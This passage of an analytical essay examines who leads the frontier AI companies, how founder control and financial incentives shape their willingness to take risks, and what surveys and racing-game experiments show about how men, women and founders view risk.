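| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Biophysicist, then AI researcher at Baidu, Google and OpenAI | 7 (1) | The board; a trust elects four of its seven directors |
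| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | AI researcher | 3 (0) | Alphabet's management |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Start-up founder; head of Tesla and SpaceX | 12 (0) | Holders of SpaceX's class B shares, in effect Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founded Facebook as a student | 5 (0) | In effect, only himself |
| Mistral AI (France) | Arthur Mensch | AI researcher at DeepMind | 3 (0) | Depends on the company's own articles |
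| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng | Hedge-fund founder | 1 (0) | In effect, only himself, as majority owner |

All seven are men. Women hold three of the 42 founding places, or 7%: Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, and Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata at OpenAI. (Musk fills two places, and the OpenAI figure counts everyone it introduced as a founding member in 2015.)

Women are more common one step below the top. Daniela Amodei is president of Anthropic and chairs its board, Gwynne Shotwell is president of SpaceX, and Dina Powell is president of Meta. These posts also change hands quickly, so a count of women executives can be out of date within months. Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reports that OpenAI lost two senior women in 2026: Fidji Simo, who stepped back because of illness, and Denise Dresser, whose successor as head of revenue is a man.

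The seven men have different career backgrounds. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg fit the stereotype of the start-up founder, and two of them left university without a degree. Amodei, Kavukcuoglu and Mensch all have doctorates and started out as researchers. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* says that founders in the wider industry are also often "researchers at heart, not entrepreneurs".

### How many women, and by whose count

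In October 2026, the Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* reported that women remain underrepresented in AI leadership and technical roles, but the center's own measurements are mostly about the public and the press. In a sample drawn from more than 78,000 American news articles about AI, headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often. Every headline that names Altman adds to the men's total, so these figures show who is famous more than who works in AI.

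Estimates of women's share of the AI workforce depend on who counts as working in AI. The World Economic Forum, using LinkedIn profiles, put it at about 30% in 2023. A year later the Berlin think tank Interface, using a different database, found that women made up 22% of AI professionals and under 14% of senior executives in the field. Both estimates cover the field worldwide, and the share at any one frontier company could be quite different.

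Figures for venture funding need even more care. In Africa, women received 10% of start-up equity funding in 2025, or about $254 million, and no company run by a woman raised growth-stage funding, according to figures from the investment firm Partech reported in Daily Maverick. In the United States, companies founded only by women have for years received roughly 2% of venture funding, by PitchBook's count. The share is much larger for companies with at least one woman founder, and a single company can now change that share considerably. Anthropic, with one woman among its seven founders, had raised $141 billion by June 2026.

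Mira Murati's Thinking Machines is another exception. It raised $2 billion, nearly eight times what women founders across Africa raised in 2025.

The evidence on ethnicity, class and education is thinner. Liang is Chinese, Kavukcuoglu is Turkish, and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, grew up in India, though critics often describe the group as white. The research staff are even more international. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are reliable on where people studied but only a rough guide to their ethnicity.

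American employers have long had to report their staff's race and sex to the government, though the public sees a company's figures only if the company publishes them. Employers don't have to report what their employees' parents did for a living, so claims about class rest mostly on the biographies of a few famous people.

Even a perfect head count would show only who is there, not how they make decisions. Men lead all the frontier companies, so the leaders' sex can't explain why one company behaves differently from another. It might affect something that all the companies do, such as racing, but testing that would require a comparison with companies not led by men. The leaders' careers do differ from company to company, so they could in principle explain some of the differences in behaviour, but with only seven companies a pattern could easily be a coincidence.

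### Who can overrule the person in charge

Founder control is a founder's legal power to overrule the other owners, and it usually comes from shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns 10% of the company has 100 votes for every 90 held by the others and wins every ordinary vote. The founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority.

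At Meta this arrangement puts Zuckerberg in charge. In 2025 he had about 60% of the votes with well under a fifth of the shares, so he can choose every director and defeat any shareholder proposal. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) notes that voting power at Meta became concentrated as early investors sold their stakes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* gives an example of what such control can lead to. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. Other shareholders own most of the company, so they will bear most of the cost, although they never had the votes to change the policy.

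Alphabet also has ten-vote shares, but no single person controls it. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes between them in 2025, so they control the company only if they vote together. Together they could elect a board that would replace Pichai. The head of Google DeepMind ranks below Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, jointly announced the August changes, and Pichai presented them to the staff. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the restructuring to delayed models and a string of senior departures. The head of a lab inside a large company has bosses who may care about such delays, and he has no special shares to protect his position.

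Musk's position at SpaceX is the strongest. According to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, he controls 85% of the votes. Wang and Binnie report that only holders of the ten-vote class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chair, so he can in effect vote on his own dismissal. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, told them the clause is unusual because a board can normally dismiss the chief executive, even when a founder can later replace the board.

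Musk's voting control of SpaceX lets him spend its satellite earnings on the AI race, and a shareholder who thinks this unwise can do little except sell. CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that the combined company spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in 2025, more than double the year before. Its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which paid for part of the company's spending, but the company as a whole lost $4.9 billion.

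The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. The business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, not outsiders who suffer harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* describes a board chaired by Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, with two new members from banking. Legally, Altman is far easier to dismiss than Musk or Zuckerberg, and an earlier board did dismiss him. OpenAI (2023) announced that its directors had lost confidence in him, and noted that the independent ones held no equity in the company. He returned within days, which suggests that a board's legal power is less effective when staff and investors side with the chief executive.

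Anthropic has the most complicated structure. It has five classes of common stock, and only one of them was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported when the company filed to list its shares. Two of the other classes consist of a single share each:

- The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys. It belongs to a company whose members are the seven founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei needs three of the others on his side.
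- The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and a majority of directors could dismiss Amodei.

The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of shares, vote with them. He also considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health.

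Anthropic's founders can lose their special voting power. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a clause that takes effect if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, the founders' share and the employees' special shares disappear. Until then, seven people share the kind of power that Musk holds alone. This should reduce the danger from one man's temperament, but it helps less against the danger of a shared culture, because the seven left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and some have known each other for more than a decade.

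These arrangements weaken the argument that anyone in the job would do the same because shareholders would dismiss a leader who slowed down. Musk and Zuckerberg could lose customers, researchers and access to capital by slowing down, but they would keep their jobs. Founder control therefore makes the founder's character matter more, and it could protect a cautious founder too. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

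### Who gains and who bears the loss

Founders hold much of their wealth in their own companies. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the November 2026 offering price of $83 a share, or about $20 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with roughly $4 billion. The pledge weakens the motive of personal greed, but a founder who hopes to fund charity with the shares still wants their price to rise.

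Altman's conduct is harder to attribute to financial gain, because he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If he had no other financial interest in the company, what he did in those years needs another explanation, such as ambition, belief or the wish to keep giving investors good news.

A simplified example shows how a financial stake can distort a decision. Suppose a founder is deciding whether to launch a system that has a 98% chance of working, which would make her shares worth $10 billion. There is a 2% chance that it instead causes a disaster that makes her shares worthless and costs other people $1,000 billion. Her expected gain is 98% of $10 billion, or $9.8 billion, and other people's expected loss is 2% of $1,000 billion, or $20 billion. The launch is attractive to her even though the expected damage to others is about twice her expected gain.

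The launch may still be a good idea, because customers and other shareholders may gain more than $20 billion. But her own calculation would give the same result if they gained nothing.

Now suppose that six months of extra testing would halve the chance of disaster to 1%, but let a rival take some of her customers, so that success is worth only $9.5 billion to her. Testing would lower her expected gain from $9.8 billion to about $9.4 billion, so she skips it, even though it would save everyone else $10 billion in expectation. Testing would pay off for her only if a disaster cost her a further $39.5 billion of her own money, about four times the most her shares could ever be worth.

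The law doesn't normally make her pay that, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. It doesn't protect people from claims over their own wrongdoing. Victims can sue the company, but it can only pay what it has. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, about 13% of the damage in the example, and its suppliers would want some of that too. Insurance usually gives a company a reason to be careful, because insurers charge careless customers more. But Anthropic warned investors that it might not be able to get insurance for a catastrophic AI incident, because the damages could be too large.

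The argument applies best to disasters that would leave the founder safe and comfortable, such as a huge cyberattack on strangers. If the disaster kills everybody, she dies too, so "nothing on failure" no longer describes her position. Someone who takes that risk for money must believe that it is very small or, as in Tan's model, that a rival's system would be more dangerous.

Venture capital also encourages long shots. A fund that puts $10 million into each of ten companies ends up with $200 million if all ten have modest plans and double the money. If all ten instead have wild plans, each with a 10% chance of returning fifty times the investment, the fund can expect $500 million on average, even though there is about a one in three chance that every company fails. The manager typically keeps a fifth of the profits and pays none of the losses, which makes the wild plans even more attractive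 to the manager. If one of the companies could also hurt outsiders, the fund has little financial reason to consider that harm, because it can't lose more than the $10 million it put in.

An investor can back ten companies, but a founder has only one, so a plan with a 90% chance of failure would probably leave her with nothing. That ought to make her more careful than her investors. Founders can now reduce this risk through secondary sales, selling some of their shares to investors long before the company lists. According to Axios, this early money is one reason AI founders leave so readily. Its example is Lilian Weng, who left Thinking Machines a year after it raised $2 billion and returned to OpenAI. Selling early gives a founder less to lose if the company fails, but also less need to take big risks to get rich.

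Much of the largest companies' money now comes from suppliers and competitors. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement alongside the listing. Alphabet's Google already held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, or about 7% of the company, and SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic. Google and SpaceX would therefore both profit if Anthropic won the race. Google's stake would give it a somewhat larger share of the prize than Tan assumed a loser would get, but still far less than the half that would end the race in his model.

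### Listings and bills

A stock-market listing gives outsiders a new way to put pressure on a company, because any delay can affect its share price the same day. Private companies already face some of this pressure. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investor whose investment in OpenAI was to reach about $65 billion, fell 13% in one day on news that OpenAI might postpone its listing, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026).

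In September 2026 Altman said that listing OpenAI that year would be "ill-advised" because the company had so much to do on safety, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). But in June The Decoder, relying on unnamed sources in The New York Times, had reported that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 because markets were volatile and Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion. Both reasons may be sincere, but the commercial one came first and would have been enough, so the delay is weak evidence that Altman gave up anything for safety.

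Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), its founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell, so the share price in late 2027 will matter more to them than the first-day price. After the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep, at least when the pressure comes from shareholders.

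Anthropic also has suppliers to pay. It has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due. The contracts include $111 billion for Google's cloud and $110 billion for Amazon's, both payable "regardless of actual usage". According to Reuters figures in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report on the October filing, about 80% of at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments was either payable regardless of use or impossible to cancel.

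A contract like that makes a pause more expensive. If Anthropic paid for computers by the hour, it could save money by switching them off during six months of safety work. Instead, it has to pay whether the machines are training a new model or standing idle. This pressure is limited, because a pause in training wouldn't stop customers paying for existing models, and the company could get through a slow year with its cash and the roughly $79 billion from the listing.

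Anyone who replaced Amodei tomorrow would inherit those bills, which is the best argument that a new leader would change little. But the founders chose to sign the contracts, and the company was designed to protect them from their investors. They would no doubt reply that a company without enough computing power can't compete. To judge how much the leader matters, we would need to know whether a more cautious founder could have signed for half as much and still kept the company close to the leaders.

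## Surveys of attitudes to risk: men and women, founders and the public

Founder control lets a leader's character influence a company, but it doesn't show whether those leaders have unusual characters. Surveys provide a little evidence on this by measuring how dangerous men and women think AI is, how willing each group is to take risks, and how founders compare with managers and employees. No published survey covers the heads of the frontier AI companies, so the evidence comes from the larger groups they belong to.

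### Men, women and the risks of AI

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*, measured risk attitude and risk perception in the same people, which few surveys of AI do. According to *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, in The Brighter Side of News, 3,049 members of an online panel in the United States and Canada were surveyed in November 2023. They rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages are just below the middle of the scale, so women were on average less sure than men that generative AI is worth the risks, but not against it.

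The figure of about 11% in Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) is the difference between women's and men's average scores on whether the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. The article describes women as 11% more likely than men to think that they do, but a difference in averages doesn't measure how many people are on each side.

A better way to judge the gap is to compare it with the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 usually have a standard deviation of about 2.5 to 3, which would make this 0.49-point gap about 0.16 to 0.2 standard deviations. The gap can't be much less than 0.1 standard deviations, because the standard deviation on such a scale can't exceed 5. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, a woman picked at random would see more risk than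 a man picked at random about 56% of the time.

Other surveys find gaps of this size between men and women, but not always in the same direction. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 1,151 people, women were about 0.12 standard deviations more afraid of machines rebelling, while men were more anxious about AI taking their jobs, by about the same amount.

To measure risk attitude, Borwein and colleagues offered people an imaginary choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The two are worth the same on average, so anyone who prefers the certain money is at least slightly risk-averse. More women than men chose the certain money. Men and women who chose the gamble thought AI about equally risky, and a clear gap appeared only among those who took the certain money. Euronews (2026) reports the same result.

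That matters for the argument about founders, because women who start AI companies are unlikely to be a random sample of women. If most of them would take the gamble, they may see AI much as male founders do. A single hypothetical question is a crude test, though, because it groups mildly cautious people with terrified ones. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, a review of the research, also warns that the difference between the sexes is smaller and less consistent than economists used to believe.

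The other explanation is exposure, since women do more of the clerical and administrative work that AI could automate and hold fewer of the technical jobs it could make more valuable. Borwein and colleagues used education as a rough measure of how well a person could adapt. People without degrees saw more risk, but women still saw more than men with the same education. Founders have the opposite exposure, because their shares rise in value as AI spreads. They could therefore see less danger than the public does, whatever their sex.

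The researchers also ran an experiment in which people read about a company considering generative AI and rated their support for adopting it. When the company was certain to create more jobs than it destroyed, men and women supported adoption about equally. When the chance of a net gain in jobs was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

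The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because lowering the chance of a good result makes the prospect worse as well as less certain. At 30%, the company will probably not create more jobs than it destroys. Women might dislike the uncertainty, or they might care more about the jobs. A cleaner test would compare a company that will certainly neither gain nor lose jobs with one that has an even chance of gaining or losing a hundred. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women's support for regulation rose as job losses became more likely, while men's barely moved, which fits either explanation.

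### The white male effect

Researchers noticed a similar pattern in the early 1990s, when the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues were analysing a survey of environmental dangers. "We just happened to run the data by race and gender," he told Science News' *Risky Business*. White men stood out from everyone else, a pattern that became known as the white male effect.

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey of 1,512 Americans conducted between November 1992 and January 1993. Respondents rated 25 hazards, from nuclear waste to suntanning, on a four-point scale. White women rated every hazard as riskier than white men did, but nonwhite men and nonwhite women gave similar ratings and differed significantly only on stress.

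If biology made men less fearful, the survey should have found a difference between nonwhite men and women too. It didn't, though with only 214 nonwhite respondents it could have missed a modest one. The result still led Flynn and colleagues to look for an explanation in power, status and trust. They suggested that white men may worry less about hazards because they run, and profit from, many of the activities that produce them.

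The 60% of white men with the highest ratings saw as much danger, on average, as women and nonwhite men did. Flynn and colleagues found this by removing white men, starting with the lowest overall rating, until the average of those left matched everyone else's. They had to remove 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, although later papers usually put this low-rating group at 30% or a third. About 15% of white women and 11% of nonwhite people also scored in the low range.

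This method would find a low-scoring minority of white men even if there were no distinct type of fearless white man, because removing the lowest scores raises any group's average. Suppose white men's ratings followed the same bell curve as everyone else's, only half a standard deviation lower. The method would then pick out 30% of them. To pick out 40%, the curve would have to be about 0.64 standard deviations lower, and 18% of everyone else would then score in the same low range, compared with the actual figure of 14%. White men were therefore only slightly more concentrated at the low end of the ratings than a simple shift would predict.

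The low-risk men were better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents. About 48% of them trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31% of the rest. They were also more likely to agree that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent (32% compared with 21%). Critics accuse AI founders of doing something close to this, but about two-thirds of the low-risk men didn't agree that it was acceptable.

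In *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with a new national survey. White men again rated risks lower than other groups did, though the division was less clear than before. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2005) note in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* that Asian American men viewed some risks much as white men did. So even in these surveys, the men who rated risks low may have had something other than being white in common.

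In the best-known explanation, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) argue that people tend to dismiss evidence of danger when it threatens an activity that gives their group its standing. For example, a man whose neighbours respect him because he runs the chemical plant could lose their respect as well as money if they decide that the plant is poisoning the river, so he will want much better evidence of poisoning than they do.

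A survey of 1,800 people by Braman and colleagues supported this. They measured whether people preferred competition to solidarity and hierarchy to equality, and asked them about environmental damage, guns and abortion. They found that sex and race made a difference only in combination with these values. The white male effect came from men who favoured both hierarchy and individualism. White men with egalitarian values had their own fears, which served their group's standing.

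The theory implies that people who owe their standing to AI will doubt that it is dangerous. That fits most heads of the larger technology companies, who have dismissed talk of extinction, but not Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The theory could account for these three if it also held that building something dangerous gives a person more standing than building something harmless, but it would then predict both dismissal and alarm.

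Later studies mostly support a social explanation over a biological one. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) tested whether people see more danger because they feel vulnerable and unfairly treated, and found that those feelings explained part of the pattern, though sex and race still mattered. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, a survey of people living among the chemical plants of Louisiana's "Cancer Alley", again traced most of the difference to relatively extreme views, including those of risk-accepting white men. *The White (Male) Effect and Risk Perception* (Olofsson and Rashid, 2011) found no real difference between men and women in Sweden, but people with a foreign background saw more risk than native Swedes. It suggested that the sexes agree in Sweden because they are more equal there.

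The link between conservatism and seeing less risk may not hold for AI. The men in Flynn's study who rated risks low were unusually conservative, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that conservatives saw more risk than liberals in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI. Men still saw less risk than women.

### AI experts and the public

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

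The experts' views also differed by sex. About 63% of the men expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the women. Among the men, 53% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 30% of the women.

To compare these gaps with the earlier ones, we can assume that optimism follows a bell curve and that everyone above some point on it answers "positive". The gap between male and female experts is then about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the gap in the Borwein survey. The gap between experts and the public is about 1.1 standard deviations. Even female experts were more than twice as likely as the public to expect good results.

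So the gap between people who work on AI and everyone else is larger than the gap between men and women who work on AI. This suggests that the field's culture, or selection into the field, explains more of the difference than its share of men does. The survey doesn't show whether people enter the field because they are hopeful or become hopeful after some years in it. It also doesn't show why male and female experts differ. If more of the women study bias or AI's effects on society, and more of the men build models, the gap may have more to do with specialty than with sex.

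It would be more useful to compare how likely male and female researchers think a catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and more than a third of respondents put it at 10% or higher. But no large survey of AI researchers appears to have published these estimates separately for men and women.

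Pew's results don't fill that gap, because a person can expect AI to do a lot of harm through discrimination and lost jobs and still think extinction is a fantasy. Kate Crawford argued more or less this when she complained about affluent white men who fear an AI apex predator. If many women in the field agree with her, they may be gloomier than the men about AI in general but less worried about extinction.

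### Founders and their own chances

In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners to estimate their chances of success. Of these owners, 81% gave themselves at least a seven in ten chance, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% gave other businesses like their own at least a seven in ten chance. Badly prepared owners were about as confident as well-prepared ones. About half of new American businesses close within five years, though some owners close for reasons other than failure.

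These owners had already committed their savings when they answered, so doubting their prospects would have done them little good. Their optimism might have led them to start the business or developed afterwards. Most of them also ran small firms, which are very different from an AI laboratory with billions of dollars to spend.

The most relevant finding for AI seems to be that the owners rated their own prospects so much more highly than those of similar businesses. In Tan's model of a race, a leader who thinks his own system is the safer one hurries to deploy it. If founders overrate their own safety as much as these owners overrated their prospects, such rushed deployment could be common. Nobody has tested whether founders who overrate their business prospects also overrate the safety of their systems.

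The evidence that founders like risk for its own sake is weaker. Stewart and Roth (2001) pooled earlier studies in *Risk Propensity Differences Between Entrepreneurs and Managers* and found that entrepreneurs were more willing to take risks than managers, especially if they wanted their companies to grow and not just to support a family. Miner and Raju (2004) replied with studies the review had left out, some of which found entrepreneurs more cautious than managers, and argued that the question was still open.

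*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) may explain the confusion about entrepreneurs' attitudes to risk. It compared 2,288 Dutch entrepreneurs, managers and employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk-averse than the other two groups, but in choices with real money, the entrepreneurs differed from the others only in minding losses less.

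If that is right, the typical founder takes risks more from underestimating them than from knowingly accepting them. Better information might then help, at least with some founders.

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and heads of technology companies. The respondents were liberal on redistribution, social issues and trade but conservative on regulation, particularly of employment, a combination few other rich Americans hold. Computer science students at Stanford showed some of the same leanings when compared with biology students. The computer science students had no companies to protect yet, so incentives can't be the whole explanation.

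These founders are not much like Flynn's low-risk men, who were more likely than other people to oppose a more equal distribution of wealth and to think that equal rights had gone too far. The two groups share only a dislike of outside control, so technology founders are not simply an example of the white male effect. The survey of founders dates from 2017, and some of the industry's leaders have since moved to the right.

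### From a small gap to a nearly all-male list

A small difference in averages becomes a larger imbalance at the extremes. Suppose that men are on average 0.2 standard deviations more willing to take risks than women, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Suppose also that only people far above the male average become founders of frontier AI companies. The table shows how many would qualify. The last column assumes that women make up 22% of the pool, Interface's estimate of their share of AI professionals.

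| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the male average | Men above it | Women above it | Men per woman, from equal numbers | Women's share, from a pool that is 22% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.07% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.001% | 2.4 | 11% |

A gap between men and women that is hard to notice in everyday life makes men twice as common as women among people three standard deviations above the average. But if founders were drawn from that group, and the pool had equal numbers of men and women, a third of founders would still be women. At the seven companies, 7% of founders are women, or about 13 men for each woman. An equal pool with the same cut-off would produce that ratio only if the gap were about 0.7 standard deviations.

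Most of the imbalance in the table arises because women make up only 22% of the field. A small difference in risk attitude would lower their share of founders only to about 13%, or five or six of the 42 founding places. Women hold three. With numbers this small, chance could explain the rest of the gap, and so could investors who prefer to fund men.

A larger gap would change this, and Pew's male and female experts differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in their optimism about AI. If a founder needed to be two standard deviations more optimistic than the average male expert, a pool that was 22% women would produce a group of founders that was about 4% women. Selection for optimism alone could then explain the whole list, though Pew's question may not have measured the kind of optimism that makes people start companies.

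These figures depend on the far ends of the curves, where surveys have hardly any respondents. Even if men and women had the same average, a 10% wider spread in men's answers would make men 2.4 times as common as women beyond three standard deviations.

The same calculation implies that the men and women who pass the cut-off differ little in their appetite for risk. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations and a cut-off of two, the men who qualify average 2.37 standard deviations above the male average, and the women who qualify average 2.35 above it, so the difference between them is about a tenth of the original gap. If founders are selected this way, choosing more women through the same process would produce leaders with almost the same appetite for risk.

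### What people say and what they decide

People who report the same worry may still behave differently. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compares how often men and women who named the same danger used generative AI. Among 490 people who worried about its effect on mental health, 24% of the men and 12% of the women used it frequently. Among 1,400 people who worried about losing human agency, about 11% of each sex used it frequently. Fear of AI is therefore a rather poor guide to how someone will use it. The respondents were also deciding only for themselves.

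A chief executive decides with investors, staff and rivals in mind. Her answer to a survey would also be a public statement that customers and regulators might read. She could sincerely say she is cautious and then approve an early release because a competitor is about to launch.

Most of these surveys cover risks to people's own money, jobs or health. People may be more or less cautious about risks that fall mainly on others. Flynn's question about imposing small risks without consent comes closest to the decision AI founders face, but nobody seems to have published their answers to it.

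## Experiments on culture, competition and risk-taking

Experiments require people to make choices, usually for real money, whereas surveys only record what they say about risk. The researcher can also change one thing, such as the odds or what the game is called, and keep the rest the same. The participants so far have mostly been students, online workers and bankers, so applying the results to the heads of AI companies takes some extrapolation.

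### An AI race for two pounds

The closest test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Players recruited through the website Prolific were paired to run rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy" (the instructions didn't mention AI). In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward one step. Unsafe moves it one and a half steps and also earns more in that round, whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, the race has a 0.2 chance of ending after each round, so players don't know which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2.

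The risk also applies only at the end, and only to the winner, or to both players if they tie. The winner's chance of losing everything equals a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of losing everything.

Over a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. At the two higher levels, both would do better if both chose Safe. But a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets about 5 points. If these were the only two strategies, both players choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe would each be stable outcomes at 60% and 90%, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

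The analysis covered 338 players, including 168 women and 168 men. They chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The researchers added the 10% version later. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version, so the 8-point difference between those two versions may partly reflect who was playing.

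Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This measure of risk attitude didn't predict who would choose Unsafe. If anything, the bolder gamblers chose it slightly less often. Sex didn't predict it either. Men chose Unsafe about 3 percentage points more often than women, with a margin of error from 3 points less often to 8 points more. The experiment therefore rules out a large difference between men and women in this game, but not a modest one.

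The rival's last move seemed to matter much more, though the size of the effect depends on the analysis. In one that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after their predictions had failed, players were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it, which looks like good evidence for race dynamics. In the analysis they had registered beforehand, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the difference is about 7 points and hard to distinguish from zero. Some of the apparent retaliation may just be that certain pairs chose Unsafe often throughout the game.

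The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to choose it again. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much competition adds to the risks people would take alone.

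People also behaved very differently under identical rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models, found that individual people's rates of Unsafe choice covered almost the whole possible range at every level of risk. Part of that spread comes from having different opponents. Still, it is some evidence against the view that anyone in the same position would act alike, because these people were in the same position and chose differently.

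The language models also varied, choosing Unsafe from 17% to 83% of the time over the first five rounds, depending on the model, while humans averaged 56%. When leading races with three to five players, the small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63% if it described a bold one. Among humans, by contrast, risk attitude did not predict choices. The prompt is an instruction, however, and a model may follow it without understanding the race. In a separate check, another model remembered the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

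### When everyone shares the loss

In the race game, the player who takes the risk bears the financial loss, so a player who ignored everyone else's interests would have no special reason to choose Unsafe. Critics of AI founders, by contrast, object that other people will bear most of the damage.

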